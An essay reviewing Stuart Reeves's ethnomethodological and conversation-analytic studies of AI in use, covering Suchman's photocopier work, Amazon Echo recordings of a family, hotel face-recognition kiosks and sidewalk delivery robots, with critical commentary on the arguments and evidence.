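# Stuart Reeves on studying AI in use with ethnomethodology and conversation analysis

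## What Reeves proposes and where the approach comes from

Stuart Reeves is an associate professor of computer science in the Mixed Reality Lab at the University of Nottingham, in England. He studies what people do with interactive technology in places such as museums, homes and city streets. On his university page, he notes the "considerable hype" around robots and AI and writes that "we are better off looking at concrete examples" of both in use if we want to know what kind of thing we are dealing with.

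Reeves's concrete examples are episodes, such as a family at dinner competing for control of a smart speaker, a hotel guest composing her face for a camera, or a pedestrian stepping around a delivery robot. He and his co-authors collect them through in-situ studies, which examine a system where people ordinarily use it, as they go about their everyday activities. Benchmark scores and stage demonstrations leave those activities out. His method of analysis comes from two schools of sociology, ethnomethodology and conversation analysis, often abbreviated together as EMCA.

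### Ethnomethodology and conversation analysis

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods people use to produce orderly activities and make them recognisable to one another. Following his work, Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff developed conversation analysis, which uses recordings and detailed transcripts to study how people organise talk and other conduct turn by turn.

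An exchange from Frankel's work on medical consultations, reprinted in Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), shows what that involves. A patient asks a doctor to confirm that chemotherapy won't have any lasting effects on having children. The doctor doesn't reply for 2.2 seconds. The patient says, "It will?" and the doctor answers, "I'm afraid so." The patient's question calls for an answer from the doctor in particular, so the silence counts as the doctor's. The question is also worded to favour a "no", which would have been easy to give at once. The patient therefore hears the delay as bad news and reverses the question, so the doctor can now deliver the news by agreeing.

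An analyst can follow this without guessing at anyone's private thoughts, because the patient's second question shows how the patient took the silence, and the doctor's reply confirms that interpretation. Turn-by-turn analysis means reading each contribution as the participants had to read it, as a response to what came just before and as something the next person will respond to. It depends on recordings because hardly anyone interviewed afterwards would remember a 2.2-second pause.

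Here, a "member" is anyone competent in the ordinary practices of a setting, such as the patient and the doctor in the consulting room or any pedestrian on a street. An action is "accountable" when a person does it in a way that lets others present see what it is and, if need be, ask for or give reasons for it. The doctor's silence is accountable in this sense, which is unrelated to legal responsibility.

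The two schools overlap but differ. Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2025), in *AI in situated action*, reviewed more than 50 EMCA publications on AI and found that most apply concepts from conversation analysis, such as turn-taking and repair (the ways speakers fix trouble in hearing or understanding). They call the relationship between the two schools in this area "tortuous". Reeves leans towards ethnomethodology, so he also asks what researchers and engineers are doing when they describe a machine as intelligent.

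### The photocopier and the category mistake

Reeves draws most of his argument from two older works. Lucy Suchman was an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and her thesis, quoted above for its medical example, became a book in 1987. She opposed the view, then standard in cognitive science, that a plan in the head produces a person's actions. She opens by comparing two navigators. A European charts a course and steers to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by wind, waves and stars; he can point to the objective at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that all action, "however planned or unplanned", is fundamentally like the Truk navigator's.

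Suchman's test case was a large photocopier with an "expert help system". The system asked users about their originals and the copies they wanted, selected a plan and displayed it as instructions, one screen at a time. Its designers treated whatever the user did next as a step in that plan. Suchman analysed video recordings of people using the machine for the first time. She set out her transcripts in columns, separating the small part of the users' talk and actions that the machine could detect from the rest.

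In one episode, two people wanted four copies of a document several pages long. The instruction on the screen was to load all the originals, but they loaded only the first page, as they would have on an older copier that took one page at a time. Sensors detected paper in the tray and the next instruction appeared, which the users took as a sign that they had done the last step correctly. The machine then made four copies of the first page. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at the screen. Anyone who knew the machine would have caught the misunderstanding at that point, but the screen showed only that the copies were ready, which fit both her understanding and the designers'. She replaced page one with page two and looked for the instruction to start. Neither she nor the machine could proceed, because the program was still closing the first job and required an empty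 tray before it would go on. Nothing on the screen explained this.

This evidence comes from first encounters with one machine. Suchman concedes in a footnote that one could easily imagine a test for this particular error, but replies that such a test is a substitute for what people learn by listening to each other. The user's question had already revealed the mistake, and the machine had no access to the question. An assistant with a microphone and a current language model could have access to it, so that part of her diagnosis is specific to the technology of the 1980s. Her point about plans has dated less. In an example she develops, a shopping list gives the outcome of a trip to the supermarket but leaves out how to find the beans. Instructions of any kind leave similar work to the person following them.

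Suchman watched people using a machine, whereas Button, Coulter and colleagues (1995), in *Computers, Minds and Conduct*, criticised the vocabulary applied to machines. They draw on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle to ask whether any machine can "think" or "understand" in the ordinary senses of those words. A category mistake, a term Ryle (1949) made famous in *Descartes’ myth*, is treating a thing as if it belonged to a logical type other than its own. In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, and then asks where the university is. Button and his co-authors hold that someone who credits a computer with understanding language makes this kind of mistake.

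Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known of AI's other critics, argued that the AI of the 1960s and 70s lacked essentials such as embodiment and tacit knowledge, which an engineer could take as a list of things to add. If the category-mistake argument is right, improving the machine would not solve the problem, because the mistake is in how the machine is described.

### The 2022 essay

In *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he drafted in 2021, Reeves (2022) considers what EMCA should now do about AI. He writes for fellow researchers and spends more of the essay on dangers than on opportunities.

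The term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, refers to an aspiration, and Reeves thinks this makes the field's boundary unstable. Researchers can disown a disappointing system and claim a triumph such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Spam filters and auto-correct also descend from AI research, but they have become so ordinary that hardly anyone counts them as AI. An analyst who sets out to study "AI" has therefore already accepted a boundary that others drew. Reeves suggests studying how people draw and redraw that boundary for their own purposes.

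The linguist Emily Bender, whom Reeves cites elsewhere, similarly argues that the umbrella term makes separate systems for protein folding, chess and translation look like one flexible technology (Bender, 2026). Her criticism fits protein-folding programs, but it applies much less to the general-purpose models of 2026, since a single model can translate, write software and prove theorems. Reeves's argument is safer because it concerns how people use a label and doesn't depend on how engineers build the systems.

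Reeves coined the term "agentification" for treating a machine as a marvel that acts alone, detached from the people who make it work. In his account, researchers look after and promote the machine, but their work is then left out of the story, along with what its users do. Reeves and Porcheron (2022), in *Conversational AI*, give the clearest example. People credit a voice assistant with the ability to converse and leave out the data centres, the design process and the household where someone is talking to it. Responsibility can be left out in the same way, and Reeves mentions the confused debates over who is responsible for a self-driving car.

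Reeves and three co-authors, including Saha and Brooker, trace the habit back to Alan Turing in *Thinking Like a Machine*. They reread Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and tried to construct a simple Turing machine themselves. Turing had modelled his imaginary device on human computers, the clerks who carried out long calculations by rote. In a later report he described preparing a real machine for a new problem as "virtually only a matter of paper work". Reeves and his co-authors argue that the ingenuity goes into this paperwork, which is no longer visible once the machine runs. They accept that people can do "profoundly impressive things" with such machines, but they object to the idea that the machines set themselves up.

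The essay then goes through the forms that an engagement with AI research might take:

- Evangelism tries to win AI researchers over to EMCA or to some of its concepts. Reeves's example is Moore and Arar's book *Conversational UX Design*, which turns findings about talk into a framework for designers.
- Service means working alongside technologists and supplying them with studies, usually with lessons for design attached. He places much of his own work here.
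- A mixture of evangelism and service is also possible, since a study of a robot can carry some advocacy with it.
- Hybrid studies require ethnomethodologists to acquire the technical skills themselves and then describe technical practice from within. Close to this is a paper he wrote with Porcheron and Fischer on "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, in this case a voice-controlled vacuum cleaner.
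- Conceptual critique continues the line of Button and his co-authors, with newer targets such as "explainable AI" and "responsible AI".

Some later work fits under more than one of these headings. Albert and his co-authors (2025) used conversation analysis to devise a test for conversational AI. They compared service calls handled by an AI with similar calls between people, and used the test to question "humanness" as a benchmark.

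Reeves is wary of sociologists working in the service of technologists because of the history of human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs people's dealings with computers. HCI exists to design things, and technologists have more money than sociologists, so a sociologist who works for them can end up answering only the questions that lead to a product. HCI textbooks also turned Suchman's book into just another theory, "situated action theory", and readers kept mistaking the book for ethnography.

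One of the main hazards Reeves lists is that others will understand EMCA merely "as a method". Much of this research does consist of filming people and transcribing the result, but grouping it with questionnaires and experiments assumes that all of them answer the same question and that a researcher may pick whichever is handiest. Ethnomethodologists ask instead how people bring about the order that researchers who use questionnaires take for granted. Calling EMCA a method also carries a career risk, because HCI rewards new methods and a new method can go out of fashion. The word "method" therefore needs care when applied to this work, especially because ethnomethodologists already use it for what members do.

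The possibility underlying these hazards, named in the essay's title, is that the two fields are incommensurable, meaning they lack a common measure for settling their differences. Reeves takes from a 1993 paper by Wieder the idea that exchange between such fields may stall altogether. He finds the question of whether machines can think fairly easy to set aside, but has more difficulty with ordinary words such as "learning" and "recognition". Computer scientists borrowed these words from everyday speech and gave them technical senses, which then returned to everyday speech and mixed with the ordinary ones. An ethnomethodologist and an engineer can agree that a camera "recognised" a guest and mean quite different things by it.

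Reeves offers no solution, and his doubts extend to his own approach. He repeatedly wonders whether EMCA studies of AI add anything substantial to what Suchman had already shown, and he admits that much of what he and his colleagues wrote about voice assistants felt like a repeat of her arguments and Button's. He also leaves open how much an analyst must know about the technology. If the people in a recording don't know how a speech recogniser works, an analyst who does may see things in the scene that were not there for them, but one who doesn't may misjudge what the machine contributed.

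### "Technically accurate" and "conceptually wrong"

In July 2022 Reeves put the case more bluntly in *Being Smart About Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a conversation analysis blog. He begins with the popular picture that AI systems match or beat people at games, transcription, translation and recognising faces, so we are entering a world in which people converse with machines. He calls this picture "technically accurate" but "conceptually wrong", for two reasons. People confuse the form of a thing with its meaning, as when they treat a program that produces news articles as a journalist. They also leave out the human effort of designing, building and running the system.

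AI has become far more capable since then. Models in 2022 could write a plausible paragraph, while current agents carry out long programming jobs and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The first half of his verdict is now even more accurate. Whether the second half still holds depends on which part of it one considers.

The strand about words does not depend on how well a machine performs. Jeff Coulter, one of Button's co-authors, explains why most clearly, although his target is theories of the brain and he regards AI itself as "a valuable engineering" effort. In *Twenty-five Theses against Cognitivism*, Coulter (2008) considers a cyclist taking a corner. Her path accords with a formula relating its curvature to her speed and her loss of balance. She has never heard of the formula, so she cannot be following it. A program that simulates cornering needs only the formula. Even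 a perfect simulation would therefore not establish that the program and the cyclist are doing the same thing, and no benchmark result could settle the matter. Because the argument does not depend on performance, someone deciding whether to hand a task to a machine cannot use it to predict whether the machine will succeed.

The ordinary meanings of words also change. In a 1950 passage that Sandis and Harper (2021) revisit in *The AI of the Beholder*, Turing expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". McCarthy recommended the change. In a 1979 paper, which *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* discusses, he defended ascribing beliefs and wants to machines as legitimate and useful, and proposed new definitions for the purpose. Such change is especially awkward for EMCA because Reeves and Porcheron hold,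 with Wittgenstein, that language gets its meaning from use. If enough people come to say that a program understood them, ordinary use will have changed, and an appeal to the ordinary sense of words in 1995 will be less convincing.

Reeves's best reply is his remark about borrowed words. A new use of "understand" may be harmless in itself, but people may still be tempted to infer from it what followed from the old use, for instance that whoever understood an instruction can be held responsible for ignoring it. Read this way, the conceptual argument is a good warning about inferences, but it looks weak as a rule about what people may call their machines.

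His second reason, the missing human effort, is a factual matter, so progress in AI does bear on it. In 2022 he pointed to the "army of people" it takes to train a system to recognise a sheep. Saha and his co-authors make the stronger claim that machine computation rests on human activity "in every case, at all points". Agents now write programs and pass instructions to other agents for hours with little supervision. One can still trace each run back to the people who trained the model, paid for the electricity and set the goal, but the further back that work lies, the less it explains what the machine does in any given hour.

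Suchman's argument has a similar weakness. She raised the old puzzle of whether a device that behaves exactly like an intelligent actor is intelligent, then set it aside as "somewhat moot" because nobody could build a device that even appeared to behave purposefully. She thought this difficulty might "defend us against false impressions of success", but it no longer offers much of a defence. Reeves and Porcheron make a claim about people that may last longer. They doubt that better voice assistants would overturn their findings, because they think anyone who lives with a digital system has to learn how it behaves and adapt what they say and do to it. This prediction about conduct could turn out false. Their recordings come from several households that spent a month with Amazon's Echo speaker, a far simpler machine than the assistants of 2026.

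## Voice assistants at home and face recognition at a hotel desk

Reeves's view of voice assistants is based on recordings from a single project. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues gave five households an Amazon Echo for a month each. The Echo is a speaker with microphones and no screen. Anyone in the room can start it by saying its wake word, "Alexa", and it replies in a synthetic voice. Three households were couples, and two were families with two children. Most put the Echo in the kitchen or dining area.

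Nobody can predict when a family will use an Echo, so the researchers built the Conditional Voice Recorder to sit near it. The recorder's microphone was always on, but it kept only the latest minute of sound. When it detected the word "Alexa", it saved that minute and recorded the next one, continuing if someone said the word again. Lights showed when it was listening and when it was recording, and a button turned it off. This preserved what people were saying before they turned to the Echo, which a log of commands would have left out. The recorder did not capture gestures, glances, or talk about the Echo more than a minute before or after someone said "Alexa".

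The five months of use produced just over six hours of audio, in which the researchers counted 883 requests to the device. Many of these belonged to 185 longer sequences. The researchers took all the fragments they published from one family, the Kents (a pseudonym), as vivid examples of what they found in all five homes. Readers can check the analysis of each fragment against the transcript, but they have to trust the researchers about how typical the fragment is.

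### A family asks for a quiz

Susan and Carl Kent are at the dinner table with their children, Emma and Liam, who are about ten. They have had the Echo for roughly a week and have just played a music game on it. Emma asks her mother, "can you ask for a normal quiz?"

Susan turns Emma's question into an instruction. She says "Alexa", leaves a gap of 0.7 seconds and continues, "set us a family quiz." Then everyone waits for 2.5 seconds. In the medical consultation described earlier, the patient understood from a silence of about that length that the news was bad. Here nobody reacts, because the family had learned to allow for the Echo's delay. It sent each request to remote computers and usually took at least a second to respond.

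The Echo's voice then apologises for not finding the answer to "the question I heard", though Susan hadn't asked a question. If a person had answered her like this, she might have taken it as a comment on her manners, like "are you asking me or telling me?" None of the Kents hears it that way. Emma treats it as a failure and repeats the instruction without the "us", separating the words and pausing for half a second after "set". The Echo produces a similar apology about a question, and Susan says a quiet "well".

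Liam tries next, raising his pitch and adding "please", and Emma and Carl are laughing before the Echo responds. The Echo's third message is that it "wasn't able to understand" the question. Emma laughs as it plays, and Liam makes a high-pitched noise.

Carl says only the wake word and "family quiz", with no verb. While Susan remarks that there are some quizzes they could have, he adds a new verb, saying "enable family quiz". After 2.1 seconds the Echo offers to enable "Neil Family Quiz". Emma laughs again and Susan shouts "YES!"

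Porcheron and colleagues think the problem was the verb, since the Echo probably did not recognise "set" as a command for starting a game. Susan, Emma and Liam all kept that word. The messages gave them no reason to drop it, because they described a question that nobody could answer and didn't mention the verb. The family found a working command by listening to one another's attempts and changing a little each time, without anyone deciding whose turn it was. The transcript doesn't show whether Carl remembered "enable" or guessed it.

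Timing was part of the skill too. A request to the Echo regularly began with the wake word, followed by a gap and then the instruction. Other people learned to speak in the gap. Earlier, when Emma said "Alexa", Carl fitted "is it called beat the intro?" into the 1.3 seconds before she named the game. The family also coordinated their silence. Their laughter died down when Susan said the wake word, and they stayed quiet for another 4.5 seconds, waiting for a response. Emma said "She didn't like that" when none came.

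The researchers concluded that "conversational interface" is the wrong name for such a device. In conversation, the next speaker helps settle what the last remark was. A reply can turn an instruction into a question, or a question into a complaint, and the first speaker can accept that or object. The Echo's designers had decided in advance how the device would classify its input, and when it classified something wrongly, the Kents treated this as a fault to work around. Porcheron and colleagues therefore advise designers to think about requests and responses, and to consider what a person could do next with each response.

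### Keeping the exchange moving

Fischer, Reeves and colleagues took up that advice in *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design* (2019), using the same recordings. In conversation analysis, "progressivity" means the way people keep talk moving towards completion. Tanya Stivers and Jeffrey Robinson had shown that people prefer answers to non-answers such as "I don't know". Someone who cannot answer usually gives a reason. If the person asked doesn't answer, somebody else may answer instead.

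Fischer and colleagues divide an exchange with the Echo into a request, a response and whatever the person does next, which shows how the person understood the response. When Rob, a participant from another household, asks for a radio station and it starts playing, he says nothing more, which marks the request as complete. Only a minority of the exchanges in the recordings went this smoothly.

The Kents' quiz is their main example of a non-answer that stops progress. They contrast it with another of Rob's requests, for white noise. He draws out the word "start", and the Echo reports "trouble understanding". Rob waits 2.9 seconds and repeats the command with a shorter "start", and the noise begins. The researchers suggest the message helped because it pointed, however vaguely, to his pronunciation.

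That is weak evidence that explaining a failure helps. Rob might have spoken more crisply after any failure, and Emma did much the same after a message about a missing answer. The researchers say only that the wording "may have played a part". The Kents' attempts to start their music game, Beat the Intro, provide better evidence. The Echo asked whether Emma wanted "a station for b b intro", and she was saying "no" before it had finished. The question didn't start the game, but it let her hear how the Echo had interpreted her words and reject that interpretation within seconds.

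Repeating the transcribed words takes time, however, and on a fourth failed attempt people may prefer a short message that lets them start again. Fischer and colleagues leave designers to judge this case by case. They also propose that a system could use what the person does next as evidence of how well its last response worked. A long gap, a hesitation or a laugh would suggest a problem.

### From conversation to regulation

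*Conversation considered harmful?* (Reeves, 2019) takes the argument about names further. Reeves objects to the word "conversation" for talk with a machine because it implies that both sides are working out a shared meaning. He accepts that people "talk to" machines, since they also talk to cats and voice recorders without expecting to be understood. He proposes "conversation-sensitive design" instead, meaning that designers should study how a device fits into and around the talk of the people who use it. For example, the Echo's designers needed the wake word as a reliable trigger, but in the Kents' dining room it also created a gap in which a father could speak to his daughter.

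Reeves expected two replies: that laboratory systems were already better than the ones on sale, and that more data or new techniques would soon solve the problem. He answered that in either case a machine would still have only partial access to the situation, as Suchman's photocopier did, and that systems of every kind offered only "pre-configured ways to treat conversational phenomena". The second claim fits large language models poorly, because nobody writes out in advance how a model will interpret each remark, and it can change its interpretation when a person objects. Reeves also thought it unlikely that anyone would say in earnest that they were having a conversation with a machine. People now often say this about chatbots, which is awkward for him because he holds that it is up to the people talking to decide what kind of talk they are engaged in.

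The argument he later made with Porcheron depends less on the word, because it is about what people do with the device. In their 2023 chapter on conversational AI, they oppose a theory that the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues summed up as "computers are social actors". On that theory, people apply social rules such as politeness to computers out of habit, without thinking and without believing that the machine is a person. Reeves and Porcheron reply that people regulate a voice assistant, controlling and containing it within whatever they are doing together, rather than treating it as a participant.

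In one of their examples, Susan Kent asks her family how to tell Alexa that she has bought the things on her shopping list. In asking, she says the wake word and accidentally sets off the Echo, which starts reading the list aloud. She is surprised and someone laughs, but nobody tells the device off for interrupting, as they might a child. Susan tries to clear the list, but the Echo reads it out again. Carl waits for a gap between items and tells her what to say. He leaves out the wake word, so his advice doesn't set off the Echo.

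Regulation also covers what people let each other do. In another fragment, Emma says "Alexa" and her mother, Susan, cuts in with "no hold on a minute". Emma finishes her command anyway, repeating "resume" more loudly, while Susan talks over her, saying the wake word twice. The music her parents didn't want starts to play. Everyone in the room had equal access to the Echo, so mother and daughter had to settle who was entitled to use it by timing and volume.

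The hardest case for Reeves and Porcheron looks like good manners towards a machine. They first described it for psychologists in *Talking with Alexa* (Reeves and Porcheron, 2018). Nikos and Isabel are at a New Year's party and ask the Echo for suitable music, and it plays jazz. Isabel laughs and tells it that "this is not what we wanted", and Nikos tells it to "shut up". Isabel then apologises to Alexa on his behalf. Reeves and Porcheron hear the apology as a joke at Nikos's expense, since "shut up" was a good command for stopping the music but also a rude thing to say at a party. A believer in the social-actor theory could instead count the apology as politeness to a computer, but what happens next supports Reeves and Porcheron. The Echo responds to the apology with "hi there", and Nikos, who would hardly ignore a guest's greeting, just says "Alexa stop stop".

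This reading of the party is convincing, but it doesn't refute the theory. Isabel had an audience to joke with, but the theory is also meant to cover someone alone with a computer. Emma's "she didn't like that" may be a joke, a habit of speech or a simple way of saying that the request had failed, and we can't tell which from the recording. The three papers and the chapter draw on the same five households, and often on the same dinner, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

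### Assistants built on language models

Fischer and colleagues limited their findings to the Echo's "current command-response model". Much of the trouble at the Kents' table came from that design and would be unlikely today. An assistant built on a language model can take "set us a family quiz" as a request for a quiz and make one up. It can also interpret Emma's attempt in light of Susan's. In 2018, Reeves and Porcheron described the Echo's side of the exchange as "slot-filling", like following a simple recipe, which no longer describes how such assistants respond.

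As the machines have changed, researchers have moved from asking about a single command and its response to asking how an entire encounter unfolds. The Kents' Echo could not have sustained the service calls that Albert and his co-authors used in their 2025 test.

The Echo findings about household life are more likely to last, though only new recordings could confirm this. Even with a more capable model, the family still has to settle whether Emma may put her music on while her mother objects. Others in the room still hear what someone says to an assistant and can hold them to it. People who live with an assistant will presumably still need ways to talk about it without triggering it.

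Misunderstandings without an error message could become more common with language models. The jazz at the party came from a transcription error, which Reeves and Porcheron found in the device's logs. The Echo announced an instrumental jazz station without any sign of doubt and didn't say what words it had transcribed, so Isabel could tell that something had gone wrong but not what. When the Kents asked for a quiz, they at least heard that their requests had failed. A language model can nearly always produce a fluent reply, so a user it misunderstands is more likely to get a mistaken answer, as Isabel did, than to hear that the request failed. If the answer is long, the user may not notice the mistake.

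### Checking in by face

People at home could often laugh at a failure or give up, but a hotel guest who wants a room has less choice. Greiffenhagen, Xu and Reeves (2022), in *The Work to Make Facial Recognition Work*, studied a check-in kiosk at three self-service hotels in the Chinese cities of Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The chain's name translates literally as "no human service worker". Xinzhi Xu worked there part-time as an intern, and the team collected 78 hours of video over fifteen months between 2019 and 2021. Signs at the kiosks explained how guests could opt out. The paper shows faces unblurred because blurring would have hidden the small movements it is about.

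A guest places an identity card on the kiosk, removes it and faces a camera, which checks the face against the database entry. A voice gives six instructions: close your eyes, open your eyes, shake your head, stay still, open your mouth, close your mouth. Recognition can succeed at any point, but if it hasn't after three cycles, the kiosk announces a failure and the guest starts again. One man finished in nine seconds, while another took 63 and swore when the first attempt failed.

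Of 412 attempts to check in, 51 ended before the instructions began, because of unreadable cards, missing reservations and similar problems. In the other 361, the guest was eventually recognised, with help from staff in about 70 cases. Only 22% succeeded in the first cycle, while 64% succeeded in the second or third and 13% succeeded after at least one announced failure.

Guests began to prepare before the kiosk gave any instructions, stepping back to centre their faces in the on-screen frame and taking off hats, glasses and masks. A roommate told one guest to look at the camera, then noticed a problem and said, "Ah, the glasses." Other companions moved out of shot so that the camera would not pick up the wrong face. One woman told her roommate to "go, go, go away", and then to "go further".

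When the instructions started to repeat, guests looked for something to change. They got no explanation for the repetition, but took it as a sign that their first attempt was wrong, much as a pupil does when a teacher repeats a question. One man closed his eyes for 0.3 seconds in the first cycle, but in the second he kept them shut for 1.1 seconds, until he heard the instruction to open them. Others squeezed their eyes tighter or shook their heads more widely.

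The kiosk first told guests to close their eyes and then to open them. Of the 298 who closed their eyes, 205 had already opened them before the second instruction. Most of these did nothing when it came, 32 blinked or closed and reopened their eyes, and 47 opened them wider. When the kiosk later told guests to open their mouths, 94% of those who complied held the position until the next instruction, whereas only 31% had kept their eyes closed. Greiffenhagen and colleagues conclude that guests had learned within seconds that the instructions came in pairs. That is plausible, but eyes and mouths are not quite comparable, because people blink without thinking and a guest with closed eyes can't watch the screen. The man who changed his response to the same instruction is clearer evidence of learning, though he is only one guest.

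The researchers call this "self-disciplining work". Guests and bystanders control their faces and bodies to meet what they think the machine requires. The phrase adapts the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that people work on themselves to meet a social ideal, but here engineers have set the standard. Such discipline isn't always demeaning, and the researchers point out that musicians and gamers depend on it. At the kiosk it could be embarrassing. Roommates smiled at guests who were shaking their heads at a screen, and one gave his friend a playful kick.

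The videos show what guests believed the machine required, which may differ from its actual requirements. A man who takes off his glasses and then succeeds might have succeeded with them on. Face recognition systems often require blinks and head movements to check that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. If these actions had that purpose here, some of the guests' work was part of a security check, and a more accurate face matcher would not have removed it.

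Greiffenhagen and colleagues go too far when they argue that machine recognition "always relies on human self-discipline", because their own introduction describes surveillance systems that identify people who don't know they are on camera. Their narrower claim, that check-in by face gives customers extra work, is sounder. Xu and Greiffenhagen extend it in *The disciplined customer* (2024), using recordings of 674 check-ins to describe guests taking over work that hotel staff used to do. The kiosk videos alone can't show whether guests do more work in total than they would at a staffed desk, because that comparison requires recordings of both.

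In 2024, officials reportedly told hotels in several Chinese cities, including Shenzhen, to stop scanning guests' faces. Quartz attributed the move to concerns about data privacy, and Semafor reported that Chinese technology bloggers welcomed it as protection against identity theft. Greiffenhagen and his co-authors had acknowledged such worries, but a camera pointed at the check-in desk could not record what happened to a guest's face data afterwards.

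## Delivery robots on public streets

Pedestrians usually haven't agreed to encounter a delivery robot, but they have to deal with it on the pavement on their way to somewhere else. By contrast, the Kents had agreed to keep an Echo in their dining room, and a guest at the hotel kiosk had at least booked a room.

Reeves studied these meetings with Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University in Sweden and Marina Cantarutti of the University of York. According to Linköping University (2024), they got the idea from online videos of robot mishaps. Reeves explains in *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public* that earlier research had concentrated on "media-friendly moments", such as people helping robots in the snow or vandalising them, whereas the team chose to study mundane encounters.

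### Following the robots

The robots belong to Starship Technologies. They are knee-high, six-wheeled boxes that weigh about 35 kilograms and carry groceries or coffee from shops to customers who order through a phone app. They had been running in Milton Keynes since 2018 and in Northampton since 2020.

Reeves and Cantarutti filmed in the two places on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. Sometimes they placed an order and followed the robot from the shop to the delivery point. At other times they waited where the robots park and followed one as it set off. One of them filmed close up with a phone while the other took a wide view with a GoPro, and they synchronised the two recordings. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) report roughly 12 hours of video and a week of observation by Pelikan in Tallinn, Estonia, which served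 as a check on what the others had seen in England. In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) report roughly 6 hours from the three days of filming.

Some people reacted openly to the robots. One pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot, another grabbed and pulled a robot's antenna, and a group of excited children blocked the way. But most people paid the robots no obvious attention. The researchers can't say how far habit explains this, because they couldn't know how often passers-by had met the robots before.

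Wheelie bins on the pavement delayed one robot, which stopped repeatedly among them for between 30 seconds and more than a minute at a time. The robots' maps covered kerbs, crossings and lamp posts but not the bins. A resident who sees a row of bins knows that it is collection day and that they will soon be gone.

### Three encounters

A window cleaner on a shopping street in Northampton or Milton Keynes saw a delivery robot coming, stopped work and moved aside to leave a gap. A person would probably have hurried through, but the robot seemed to slow down, perhaps because the space was narrow. The cleaner said "Come on, then," then said "hurry up" and gave the robot a little kick, as if to move it along.

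The cleaner cleared the way early, treating the robot as something that would see the gap and use it. His words and his kick show that he had expected it to pass more quickly. Pelikan and colleagues point out that the kick alone might look like robot abuse, but the full sequence shows that he had already interrupted his job to help the robot. They also suggest that he said "come on, then" partly to share the moment with the researcher who was filming. If nobody had been filming, he might have waited in silence, but he would still have had to wait.

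The second encounter lasted less than half a minute. A pedestrian with a shopping bag was walking a few metres behind a robot and slightly to its left. The distance between them stayed the same for about 12 seconds. The robot then slowed, drifted left, sped up a little and drifted right, which brought it close to the pedestrian and almost directly in front. It braked so hard that its back wheels left the ground. The pedestrian stopped mid-step, threw out an arm for balance and sidestepped left to overtake. The robot moved off again at that moment, so the pedestrian went right and finally got past near a road crossing.

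For those first 12 seconds, the pedestrian was treating the robot much like a person walking ahead, whose pace one can match without thinking. The outflung arm shows that the stop came as a surprise. People sometimes stop suddenly on pavements, but those behind can often see a reason, such as a dropped glove or a shop window. Here the robot's routine for avoiding obstacles had stopped it in the pedestrian's way, but Pelikan and colleagues could find no obstruction that anyone on the street could have seen. The stop was not accountable in the ethnomethodological sense, because nothing about it let others see what the robot was doing. The researchers say they saw and experienced many such stops, and Reeves and colleagues admit that their reading of this one relies heavily on their own attempts to walk behind the machines.

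Nobody on the pavement could tell whether software or a person had applied the brakes. Remote staff monitor the fleet, and the researchers sometimes speculated that an operator had taken over, but they could not tell either. They did not study the operators or the workers who charge and repair the robots. *Navigating the Last Mile*, a study based on interviews with people in the industry, covers the operators' side and describes such robots as mostly autonomous, with remote human support. Reeves and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that people in the street probably know and care little about these operations. That is reasonable for a study of pedestrians, but the omission is awkward for Reeves, whose complaint about agentification is that accounts of machines leave out the people who run them. It also limits what an engineer can learn from the episode, since a fault in obstacle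 detection and an operator's mistake would need different remedies.

In the third encounter, a robot steered around a bin with rubbish bags beside it and ended up in the middle of the pavement. Someone pushing a buggy the other way had already moved towards the shop fronts to leave room, but the robot kept driving towards the same side. The person pulled the buggy in closer and then had to stop. They blew out their cheeks while the robot straightened and went by, and set off again only when the way was clear.

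By moving over early, the person offered a way for the two to pass each other, which relied on the robot keeping to the space it had been left. When it didn't, the person gave way completely. Reeves and colleagues argue that on a British street someone with a buggy would normally go first where space is tight, and that the person's blown-out cheeks show both this norm and a recognition that it means nothing to the robot. The timing makes it persuasive that the expression reflects the norm, since the person was standing still for the robot when they made it. The expression is weaker evidence that the person recognised the norm meant nothing to the robot, because someone held up by a careless cyclist might make the same face without concluding that cyclists can't follow norms.

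Other pedestrians could adjust more easily. Two people walking side by side on a narrow pavement saw a robot approaching, fell into single file and squeezed past a metal post along the edge of the kerb, which a wheelchair user could not have done. Neither of the two fieldworkers was disabled, and they acknowledge that this shaped what they noticed and that further research should put disabled people at its centre.

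### Accommodation work

Pelikan and colleagues use the term "accommodation work" for the small, mostly unnoticed adjustments people make so that a robot can carry on. In one case, a restaurant worker taking in a delivery was about to put down a traffic cone beside an open cellar when a robot came along. He held on to the cone, pulled his trolley in, watched the robot turn one way and then the other, and pulled the trolley in further. After ten seconds, he went back to his cones. In the University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible ‘human work’ allows robots to deliver* (2024), Reeves said that designers tend to put the robot at the centre of the space, although the robot depends on people making way.

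Pedestrians step aside for each other all day, and nobody calls this work, because the adjustment is mutual. Someone walking alone, for example, will usually go around a group that is walking together. When a robot drove straight at three people on a wide pavement outside a grocery shop, the group curved around it. The robot braked, which matters for safety, but it left all the steering to them.

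The researchers go further and describe such adjustments as essential to a successful delivery. Their recordings can't establish this, because they don't show what would have happened if people hadn't adjusted. A robot that brakes for obstacles might still have arrived, only later. The papers also don't estimate how much time people spend accommodating the robots. Most of the episodes took a few seconds of someone's time, which is trivial with one robot but might not be with dozens on the same street.

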